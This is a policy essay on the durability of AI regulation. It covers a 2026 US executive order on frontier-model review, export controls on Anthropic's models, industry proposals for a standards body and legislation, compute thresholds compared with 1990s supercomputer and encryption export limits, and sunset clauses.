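The White House began work on an executive order after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. A draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days with such a model before the developer shared it with other outside partners. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May but postponed, saying he did not like "certain aspects" of it. Mitchell (2026) wrote in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that he reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI czar, and other technology leaders. The version Trump signed on 2 June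 allows 30 days.

*President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, says a developer can ask the government whether its model is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer and officials together choose which "trusted partners" get early access to help protect critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the final decision on whether a model is covered, but must first consult three other officials. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that this gives an intelligence agency a decision that might have gone to a civilian body such as NIST.

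The order's disclaimer about licensing is narrow. It provides that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. Officials therefore cannot cite that section as their authority for a licence, but they keep whatever powers they have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the order.

On 12 June the US government applied export controls, which normally restrict what companies may send abroad, to Anthropic's Mythos model and its public version, Fable. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, presumably because an online service cannot easily check each user's nationality. The models returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

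OpenAI had intended an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" when he announced it. OpenAI said it did not believe such a process should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration cleared the model for a broad launch on 8 July. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from the episode that the government was setting a policy for the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic.

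Two episodes are limited evidence of a licensing system, and only the second fits the usual pattern, in which a developer needs official approval before releasing a product. Fable was already on the market when the government acted. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and came after the fact. OpenAI agreed to a request that it could in theory have refused, but a developer has to take such a request seriously when the government has just removed a competitor's best products. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had been a disguised preapproval regime from the start, and that the two episodes confirmed it.

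Agencies had until 1 August to design the framework, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). They reportedly finished it in early August and kept it secret. In October Conner was still asking who had access to the document and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which would affect testing bodies such as Britain's. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

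### What could entrench an informal system

The most obvious beneficiaries are the trusted partners. A company that defends banks or power stations against hackers can sell a better service if it gets the strongest new model before its rivals. The NSA gains a central role in AI policy. Developers gain less because every review can delay a product, but those that officials know and trust lose less than the others.

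Secrecy protects all of these positions, whatever the reason for it. There is a good reason to classify the test, because a published list of hacking tasks would help attackers as well as developers who wanted to train for it. But a university group with a better way to detect dangerous models could not show that the NSA's test was out of date. Only people with access to the test could show this, and many of them would be officials who had chosen it or developers who had learned to pass it. Outsiders could not see the delay between new evidence and a change in the rule, which is the first of the four signs of entrenchment.

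Another problem is that case-by-case decisions leave room for the unwritten bargains in Martimort's model. A developer that releases several frontier models a year deals with the same few officials each time and has a strong reason to stay on good terms with them. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the administration's approach a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* sees it as part of a wider preference for executive discretion over ordinary rulemaking, which usually requires agencies to publish a proposal and take comments.

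The Center for American Progress worries about what a president could ask for in return. The administration could give the Republican Party's national committee early access to a model and refuse it to the Democrats, or hold back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. These cases are hypothetical, but because of the secrecy nobody outside could rule them out. Anthropic's experience gives the worry some support. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with the company since February and was trying to label it a "supply chain risk". Transformer suspected that this feud, more than fear of the model, explained the action in June. Yet the Center for American Progress, a strong critic of the administration, accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate and that another government might have done the same.

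Some companies also have direct access to the people in charge. The clearest evidence is that the order's review period fell from 90 days to 30 after technology leaders telephoned the president. The calls may not have caused the change, but a start-up founder or an academic critic could not have made them. Altman and Hassabis also sat with Trump at a working lunch during the G7 summit on 17 June, five days after the action against Anthropic. The lunch does not prove influence, but such access would matter less in a formal system with published criteria.

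### How easily the system could end

There is a good argument that the approval system will not last. Congress created no agency to run the review and no licensed testers, so few people's jobs depend on it. A president can revoke an executive order at any time, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI. The review period shrank by two-thirds in less than two weeks, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission needed about seven years to write its new reactor rules. The companies that might be expected to defend the system do not much like it. OpenAI has said it should not be permanent, and by late June some people in the industry wished for rules like the Biden administration's, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

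Revoking the order would leave the Commerce Department's export powers in place, which weakens this argument. The department needed no framework to act against Fable, and a later administration could drop the framework and still call a developer with a request. Congress would probably have to limit those powers to end the practice. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model only temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

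Such a bill would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) expects them to try to pass AI legislation despite a possibly chilly response from the White House. So anyone else would find it hard to end the informal system without the president's consent, though he could end it in a day. Congress has not yet sent him a bill to replace it, but if he vetoed a better-designed replacement to keep his discretion, the informal system would be entrenched even without an industry lobby behind it.

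### Hassabis's standards body and the FINRA model

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more formal arrangement on 14 July 2026. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy at the Council on Foreign Relations, describes his plan for a Frontier AI Standards Body. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had proved effective. Three days after Hassabis published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop.

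Both proposals copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal within the organisation, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. FINRA has no expiry date. The model appeals for AI because industry money could pay for technical staff whom a testing centre with $10 million a year cannot afford.

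It also means that developers would pay the people who judge their products, much as bond issuers pay credit-rating agencies. FINRA addresses this with a board on which public members must outnumber industry members. Nguyen and colleagues think this leaves a problem they call "composition drift", in which the public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board shifts its attention away from the public's priorities. A board of twelve public and eleven industry members, for example, would still satisfy the rule if two public members began to hope for consulting work from AI developers, but only ten of its 23 members would then be free of ties to the industry.

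Nguyen and colleagues would therefore split the work into three parts, with separate organisations and separate money:

- **Standards.** The people who define "safe" and "tested" would take no money from AI companies.
- **Infrastructure.** Developers would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through an engineering body such as MLCommons, so that different evaluators' results were comparable.
- **Evaluation.** Institutions with a record of public-interest work would test the models. The authors suggest pairing RAND, a research organisation with long experience of classified work, with a civil-liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

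Each developer would have to promise, in a single agreement, several years of funding and access to its models, including those it uses only internally, so that it could not quietly withdraw either one. At present, companies grant access one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. The proposal would also give seats to allied governments and public-interest groups, and its conflict-of-interest rules would make evaluation a career in itself rather than a step towards a job at a developer.

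In the chemical-weapons example, the split would let the six laboratories complain about a new test but give them no say over the standard. One risk of the plan is that evaluators with several years of guaranteed funding would be a small group with a lot to lose, the kind Olson expected to organise easily. Another is that a delay at any of the three organisations could hold up a new test if it needed new standards, new tools and newly trained evaluators.

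The paper's view of the science may be a better protection against entrenchment. The paper argues that nobody yet knows how to measure frontier models reliably, so a new body should certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring rather than one model's score on one day. The body should call its early results provisional, and its charter should require it to keep revising its methods. Evaluators would find it harder to defend an old test as settled if their charter called it provisional.

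### Amodei's plan for legislation

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for Congress to give the government powers to block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Two days later, the government removed Anthropic's models without the testing and auditing he wanted.

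In November, Amodei (2026) used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to set out what he called an early outline of possible legislation. The commentator Parekh (2026) describes its five principles in more detail in *AI*.

1. Developers would assess the risks of every frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or private testers that they license, would test for biological, cyber and other dangers. The government could block a release or even a training run.
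3. Outside evaluators would work inside the laboratories with the access of an employee, as bank examiners work inside large banks.
4. A developer would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
5. An agency would stop developers from training or releasing models above certain levels of capability unless their safety and security had kept up. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power.

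Parekh thinks the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train, because an agency could stop a model before anyone built it. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process for such decisions so that they are not arbitrary or secret. He also rejects a general pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

The licensed testers are the part of the system most likely to create a coalition, especially if the government licensed only a few. Testing by a public agency would avoid that problem but would need a far larger budget than the American centre has now. The waiting period could also become outdated. If developers began replacing their models every two months, a 90-day wait would be longer than the time between models, and someone would need the power to change it.

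The four arrangements differ most in who pays and who can challenge a decision.

| | Funding | Who decides | Appeal | Expiry or review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present American review | Agency budgets | NSA director decides which models it covers | None published | A president can revoke the order |
| FINRA-style body | Industry | A board with a public majority, if it copies FINRA | FINRA's route leads to the SEC and the courts | FINRA has no expiry date |
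| Nguyen and colleagues' plan | Neutral money for standards, industry money for shared tools | Separate bodies for standards, tools and testing | Not specified | Regular revision of testing methods |
| Amodei's plan | For Congress to settle | A government agency, perhaps with licensed testers | A defined administrative process | For Congress to settle |

### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

Amodei's proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture". Sacks had made the same accusation in October 2025, when he wrote that Anthropic was using fear to win rules that hurt start-ups. Amodei replied at the time that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the California law Anthropic supported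 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

Some of the plan does suit Anthropic. A newcomer reaching the frontier would need safeguards to match its model's abilities, and Anthropic already has a large safety staff and is moving more than 100 more people onto it. It has also begun to work with embedded evaluators. A law based on the plan would require several things Anthropic already does, which is the motive one of Wei and colleagues' experts described.

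Other parts are hard to explain as an attempt to shut out competitors. The plan applies only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh. If two leading developers both had to wait 90 days before using their newest models for research, neither would gain on the other. A third developer, too far behind to be covered, could use its newest model immediately and narrow the gap. The wait would also be much longer than the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself.

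Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and would keep companies liable for harm even when they had obeyed the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who thinks Anthropic's safety standards are far too low, strongly agrees with him on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company that wanted lasting protection from competitors would be more likely to ask for one national rule and protection from lawsuits. Anthropic was closer to that position in June, when its *Policy on the AI Exponential* accepted that a federal law could replace state laws on the specific safety functions it covered. By November Amodei had moved towards giving the states more freedom.

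By Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof, Sacks's charge is at most a prediction, because Congress has not enacted the plan and policy has not moved in Anthropic's favour. He could still be proved right once legislators and lobbyists start writing the details. If the plan were defeated, AI developers would still be subject to the present review, which took its final form after Sacks and others with access to the president had reportedly intervened.

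Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises an objection that does not depend on Amodei's motives. Karpf wants regulation and thinks the race between AI companies is dangerous, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei proposed to slow it down. The objection is stronger against a body that the industry pays for than against an agency under Congress, although a company can influence either by writing the first draft.

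Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk all supported Amodei's first call for a slowdown in September, but the frontier laboratories have not formed a coalition behind a law. Hours after Amodei published his November plan, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay calling for shared limits on AI capability, with no role for government and no means of enforcement.

The closest thing to a common rule is the accord on "super intelligence" that six AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its main commitments as internal controls, audits and board oversight, all voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according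 to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If it did so without changing the terms, the six companies would have a common interest in keeping a legal standard they had already agreed to meet.

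## Compute thresholds and chip export controls

Rules about computing power are easier to track than the secret American review of frontier models because they contain a published number that stays fixed while the technology changes. The United States set similar thresholds for supercomputer exports long before modern AI, so there is a record of who tried to change them and how long the changes took.

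### Three ways a threshold goes out of date

*Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, if a legislature set a threshold at the size of today's largest run, the largest run three years later would be 125 times bigger, and the rule would cover many models that nobody considered frontier. The largest known run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, already five times California's threshold.

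Most of this growth comes from higher spending. Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance as the year before, which together give the roughly fivefold annual growth in computation. The pace may slow because longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027, since those of more than about nine months make little economic sense.

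Falling prices by themselves also bring smaller firms over a fixed threshold. Better algorithms, by contrast, let a developer reach a given capability with less computation, so a dangerous model can end up below the threshold.

Suppose a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second rents for $2 an hour and achieves 40% of its full speed. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million, and a run of 10^25 FLOP costs $14 million. A mid-sized firm can spend $10 million on one run. If a dollar buys g times as much computation each year, a run that costs C today will fit a budget B after t years, where

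t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

At Epoch AI's rate of 1.49, the firm can afford 10^25 FLOP (the EU's threshold) in about ten months and 10^26 FLOP (California's) in about six and a half years. If the firm also doubled its budget every year, the wait for 10^26 would fall to about two and a half years.

Suppose that better algorithms also cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. (The real rate is hard to measure.) About 21 months from now, the firm could match today's 10^26 model on the original $10 million budget, using about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a seventh of California's threshold. The law would not cover this model, although it was written for models of that capability. A few years later, the same law would begin to cover routine models from mid-sized firms.

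When a threshold has become too low, large developers that already comply lose little by keeping it, and companies that sell compliance services gain customers. When it has become too high, developers just below it have a reason to oppose lowering it. If it has become too low in some cases and too high in others, no new number will fix the rule, and the regulator needs a different measure.

### The supercomputer limits

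In the 1990s American companies needed a licence to export computers above a certain speed. The Commerce Department rated speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which engineers calculated from a machine's design. From 1996 the department sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan could buy almost any computer, while Iran and North Korea could buy almost none. The main dispute was over the third tier, which covered about fifty countries, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

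The table combines figures from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service report, with others from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The limits shown for 1996 to early 2000 applied to civilian buyers in the third tier, and military buyers faced lower ones.

| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | What was available |
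|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | A few supercomputers, mostly American |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Still almost entirely stand-alone machines |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Machines of 4,000 to 5,000, according to a Stanford study |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Clusters of ordinary computers reaching about 70,000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | The same clusters |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Single machines of 26,000 expected within months |
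| January 2001 | 85,000 | Clusters of at least 70,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Machines near the new limit from one of ten companies named |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (new measure) | Chinese clusters among the world's 500 fastest computers |

The limit rose nearly a thousandfold in about eight years, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). Some increase was necessary because by 1998 an ordinary personal computer rated about 408 MTOPS, twice the speed that had defined a supercomputer in 1992. But the increases came unevenly, with none for three and a half years after January 1996 and then five in thirty months.

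The limit's lag behind the market is harder to establish. The Stanford study, which the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned, predicted that machines of 7,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997. The limit stayed at 7,000 until July 1999, so by that forecast it was about two years late. But GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found no empirical evidence behind the forecast. It concluded that third-tier countries could not readily buy machines of even 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. By 2000, officials were setting the limit slightly above the performance of the next machine they expected manufacturers to release, so for single machines it was ahead of the market.

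Clusters were a bigger problem because a buyer could link many ordinary computers, none of which needed a licence, and get the power of a controlled machine. A Commerce Department advisory committee reported in May 1999 that such clusters had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, and the limit did not pass that figure for another twenty months. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the whole system ineffective for this reason. But clusters were difficult to operate, and the Defense Department concluded in 2001 that they could not do everything a single large machine could, so controls on large machines may have kept some value.

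### Who lobbied, and for what

Most of the organised lobbying was for higher limits. About a dozen leading companies and trade groups formed the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports in 1998. Maibach, an Intel vice-president who represented the coalition before Congress, listed Apple, Dell, IBM and Intel among its members. *A Clash Over Export Curbs* (Stone, 1999) reports that the coalition raised its lobbying budget to $1.5 million for 1999. That January, computer executives flew to Washington and pressed the commerce secretary to relax the controls.

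A letter the coalition sent in August 2001 also prompted the January 2002 increase. The administration told Congress that servers of about 190,000 MTOPS would be widely available by early 2002, and named ten companies that would make them. GAO asked all ten and found that by May only Unisys was making them. Commerce officials said they had not studied foreign supply because industry had made its case informally.

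The law also required the president to assess every military use of the computers newly freed from controls. GAO found that the report justifying the August 2000 increase covered only 22 of 172 known uses. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) contains similar complaints about the 2001 increase, as does its *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) about the 2006 change.

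This is close to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which an industry gets rules weakened. It is nearly the reverse of the chemical-weapons example, because the companies with the most at stake wanted to change the rule. Looser controls also had drawbacks. Export licences for computers fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in fiscal 1997, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty after 17 computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence.

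Congress tightened the rules in 1997. Companies had to notify the government before they exported any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to the third tier, and the president could raise that level only by justifying the change to Congress and waiting 180 days. The industry wanted a shorter wait, and a law passed in 2000 cut it to 60 days, according to *Computer Export Controls*.

### Why the measure lasted longer than the numbers

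The Stanford study had already concluded in November 1995 that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls. Between December 2000 and April 2001, GAO, a Defense Department advisory board and a Washington think tank all recommended dropping it. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he supported ending the computer controls because no meaningful standard existed, but the 1997 law required him to keep them. In 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing that requirement. The government did not replace MTOPS until April 2006.

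According to the new rule, the old measure, MTOPS, put too much weight on short calculations that cheap multimedia chips did well, which could overstate a machine's scientific power by a factor of two. It also did not distinguish ordinary computers from specialised "vector" machines, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and matter more for weapons work. The replacement counts only high-precision arithmetic. It takes a machine's peak speed in trillions of operations a second and multiplies it by 0.9 for vector machines and 0.3 for others. Machines that score above 0.75 need a licence. A cluster of ordinary processors with a peak of 2 trillion operations a second therefore scores 0.6 and needs no licence, while a vector machine half as fast scores 0.9 and needs one.

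No group seems to have made money from MTOPS the way the laboratories in the chemical-weapons example did from their test. The delay in replacing it had other causes. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the alternatives suggested since 1999 were hard to define or needed more confidential data from manufacturers. The United States also wanted agreement from the Wassenaar Arrangement, forty countries that co-ordinate their export controls. Members of Congress who worried about China had a sincere reason to keep an imperfect control until someone found a better one.

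Officials raised the main limit again and again but "repeatedly overlooked" a level of 500 MTOPS in a section on how quickly they had to process applications, so that level stayed in place. After the new measure took effect, they resumed raising the limit, including in 2012 and 2016, according to the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) and *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016).

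### CoCom and encryption

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced a much stricter body, the Coordinating Committee (CoCom), which Western governments set up in 1949 to keep technology from the Soviet Union and its allies. CoCom could block a member's exports, whereas under Wassenaar each government decides for itself. Despite having lasted 45 years, CoCom ended in 1994 because its members no longer saw a common enemy or agreed on which countries to control.

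Controls on encryption had more determined defenders. For much of the 1990s, American companies could freely export only products with short keys, typically 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, and a fixed length gives less protection as computers get faster. In 1997 a graduate student broke a 40-bit key in a few hours with a network of university computers. Software companies and privacy campaigners wanted the limit removed, but the FBI and the National Security Agency defended the outdated limit because they wanted to keep their ability to read messages. They held out against a rich industry for several years, until the government allowed the export of most retail products with keys of any length in January 2000.

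### Who can change the AI thresholds

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained on more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, though a developer can argue that its model does not. The European Commission can change this threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. When changing it, the Commission must take account of better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk without first changing the threshold.

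Only California's legislature can change SB 53's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, although the law has a state department recommend updates every year. That process is slower, but the law's heaviest duties also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The mid-sized firm in the example would escape those duties even after it could afford a 10^26 FLOP training run. The revenue limit doesn't address better algorithms, because it can only exempt developers, not add those whose models fall below the compute threshold.

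The history of supercomputer export controls suggests that the thresholds will be easier to change than the decision to measure computation. Regulating by capability instead would require tests that everyone accepted, and nobody has them yet. Without them, computation would remain the measure even if no company defended it, for the same reason that MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) remained the measure for supercomputers.

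### American chip rules since 2022

In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, based on a chip's processing speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which exchanged data just slowly enough to stay under the limit. A year later the department changed the rule to cover the A800, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to comply with the new rule.

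US export policy then changed repeatedly. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended licensing to most of the world and capped how much computing power many countries could buy. The Trump administration announced in May that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply. It had stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April and reversed that decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain Chinese sales. In December Trump said he would allow sales of a much stronger Nvidia chip, the H200, in return for 25% of the revenue.

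Since a rule change in January 2026, officials have reviewed H200 licence applications case by case instead of presuming they would refuse them. Huamani and Rugaber (2026) reported in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* that by 11 May the department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of what the two manufacturers had requested. Not all of these approvals led to sales.

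In November 2026 the administration tightened the policy again. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned amid allegations of an affair with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that gives Chinese firms remote access to advanced chips. American officials were already investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted restricted chips to China. PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip* (2026) reported that the scandal revived debate over whether the controls were strict enough. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reported that, days after Huang resigned, the administration restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Nvidia also said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, although it still had approvals.

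### Whether the chip rules have a constituency

The payments are the most unusual feature of the chip rules because they give the government a financial stake. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's family to China in one quarter. A 25% share would come to $600 million, sixty times the annual budget of the American AI testing centre. The government would get none of this money if it banned the sales, and it would have no basis for asking for a share if companies could sell without a licence. A government that depended on the money would therefore want to keep the licensing system and keep approving sales.

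So far the money has not had that effect. The administration tightened the rules in November even though more restrictions could cost it revenue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who might be expected to care most about the income, had wanted export controls on Megaspeed and publicly criticised the Commerce Department for delaying them. He said afterwards that sales of older chips needed no further limits, which is consistent with wanting to protect the revenue.

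American AI developers benefit when Chinese competitors have less computing power, and Anthropic has campaigned for strict export controls. Chip makers have campaigned against them with at least as much money. The controls give Chinese chip makers such as Huawei a protected market at home, but these companies have little influence in Washington. Companies that track chips or screen buyers would lose work if the controls ended, but there is no sign that they have stopped the controls from being loosened.

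The closest thing to entrenchment is a gap in the rules that let Chinese companies rent abroad the restricted chips they could not buy, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. The gap stayed open for about four years after the first controls, and overseas data-centre companies and their chip suppliers profited from it. Bessent's complaint shows that the Commerce Department was slow to act against one of those data-centre companies, but not that anyone who profited caused the delay.

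### China's draft controls

China is building its own export controls. On 16 October 2026 two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft covers models that companies deploy overseas but does not cover access through programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A foreign customer could therefore keep using a restricted model that runs in China.

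The draft may also contain a threshold that will become outdated. China Money Network's *China’s Proposal to Restrict Export of AI, Chip, and Solar Technologies* (2026) reports that the draft could restrict models with 2 trillion or more parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. At least two Chinese models already exceed that size. If the final list keeps the figure, a developer could avoid the restriction by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, much as Nvidia avoided the first American limits with the A800. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called for timely and routine updates to the list, but it is too early to tell whether China will make them.

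### Entrenchment or volatility

Compute and chip rules have been far more volatile than entrenched. Officials raised the supercomputer limit seven times in about eight years, and since 2022 they have repeatedly tightened and loosened the chip rules. This volatility is not always a good sign, because a limit can change quickly for poor reasons, as in 2002, and a company cannot easily plan a data centre around rules that may reverse within three months.

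Olson's reasoning helps explain the pattern. An export control puts large costs on a few companies and spreads the benefit of greater security across a whole country, so the organised side usually wants the rule weakened. In the chemical-weapons example, by contrast, the organised side depends on the rule for its livelihood. The encryption limits lasted longer because powerful agencies had their own use for them, and MTOPS lasted because it was hard to replace.

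A compute threshold for AI could still gain defenders if a law used it to decide who must buy a product or service. Suppose California required developers to buy the $400,000 test from one of the six accredited laboratories for every model above 10^26 FLOP, and forty models a year qualified. If raising the threshold tenfold left only ten, the laboratories would lose $9 million of their $12 million in annual rent. They would have good reason to oppose the higher threshold, however much the technology had advanced.

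## Sunset clauses

Raising California's threshold would take a new law, and the six laboratories could prevent that by stalling the bill in one committee. A sunset clause ends a law, rule or agency on a fixed date unless someone renews it. With one in place, the laboratories would have to get a renewal through both chambers and past the governor, and their opponents would need to block it at only one of those steps. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Sunrises without Sunsets* recommends automatic expiry for this reason.

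### How an expiry date changes who has to win

If a bill needs to pass a committee and a floor vote in each of two chambers and then get the governor's signature, it can fail at five points. If it has the same chance p of getting past each one, independently of the others, it becomes law with probability p^5.

Critics who want to repeal the outdated chemical-weapons test have an even chance at each point, so they succeed about 3% of the time. The laboratories and their allies are better organised and have a 95% chance at each point, so they can pass a renewal about 77% of the time. The old test therefore has a 97% chance of surviving if the law is permanent, and a sunset clause cuts that to 77%.

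A test that still worked would face the same odds. With a 95% chance of approval at each point, it would lapse 23% of the time, even if hardly anyone wanted to lose it. That figure assumes the chances are independent. In practice, a bill that is popular at one point tends to be popular at the others, so the true figure should be lower. But an expiry date does not by itself separate outdated rules from useful ones, which depends on what legislators learn before they vote.

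In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) divides the political effort behind a law into enacting it and maintaining it against repeal and amendment. Permanent laws are hard to enact but then fairly easy to defend. Temporary laws are usually easier to enact, and few people bother to attack one that will soon expire, but their supporters have to get them enacted again at the end of the term. The total effort could be higher or lower than for a permanent law. A ten-year sunset clause changes little in the early years, because interest groups treat the law as permanent until the expiry date gets close.

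Expiry also reduces what a rule is worth to the groups that profit from it. If a rule pays a group v a year, and a dollar next year is worth δ today, then a permanent rule is worth

v / (1 − δ)

and a rule that ends after n years is worth

v (1 − δ^n) / (1 − δ)

The laboratories' rent from the rule is $12 million a year. If they value next year's dollar at 90 cents, a permanent rule is worth $120 million to them and a five-year rule without renewal is worth $49 million. If they expect to win each renewal 77% of the time, the five-year rule is worth about $90 million before lobbying costs. They should therefore spend less to get a five-year rule than a permanent one, but they still have a strong incentive to lobby for it.

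### Agencies, rules and presidential orders

Texas usually puts an expiry date in the statute that creates an agency, so the agency and all its rules end together if the legislature does nothing. Tennessee also puts dates on the rules themselves, which expire within a year unless the legislature renews them. A president can order federal agencies to put expiry dates on their own rules. The agency then decides whether to renew them, without a legislative vote.

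Some sunset clauses cover only the statute that contains them. The Knee Center's *There Goes the Sun* distinguishes these from general sunset laws, which schedule many agencies for regular review. Most of the evidence comes from general sunset laws in the American states.

### The Texas review cycle

Texas created its sunset review system in 1977, and it is among the best staffed. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) lists 134 entities due for review over the next 12 years, about 22 in each two-year cycle.

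1. In September 2025 the commission posted reports in which each agency assessed its own performance and problems.
2. The commission's staff examine the agency, starting with whether the state still needs it. Comments from outsiders are confidential at this stage, so a company can criticise its regulator without the regulator finding out.
3. The staff publish a report with recommendations. The agency replies at a public hearing, where anyone may testify.
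4. The commission's 12 members (five senators, five representatives and two members of the public) meet again to vote on what to recommend.
5. The legislature receives the recommendations by February 2027 and considers a bill for each agency before the session ends in June. It can rewrite the bill or ignore the advice.
6. If no bill passes, an agency with an expiry date closes, with up to a year to finish its business. If one passes, the agency usually continues for another 12 years.

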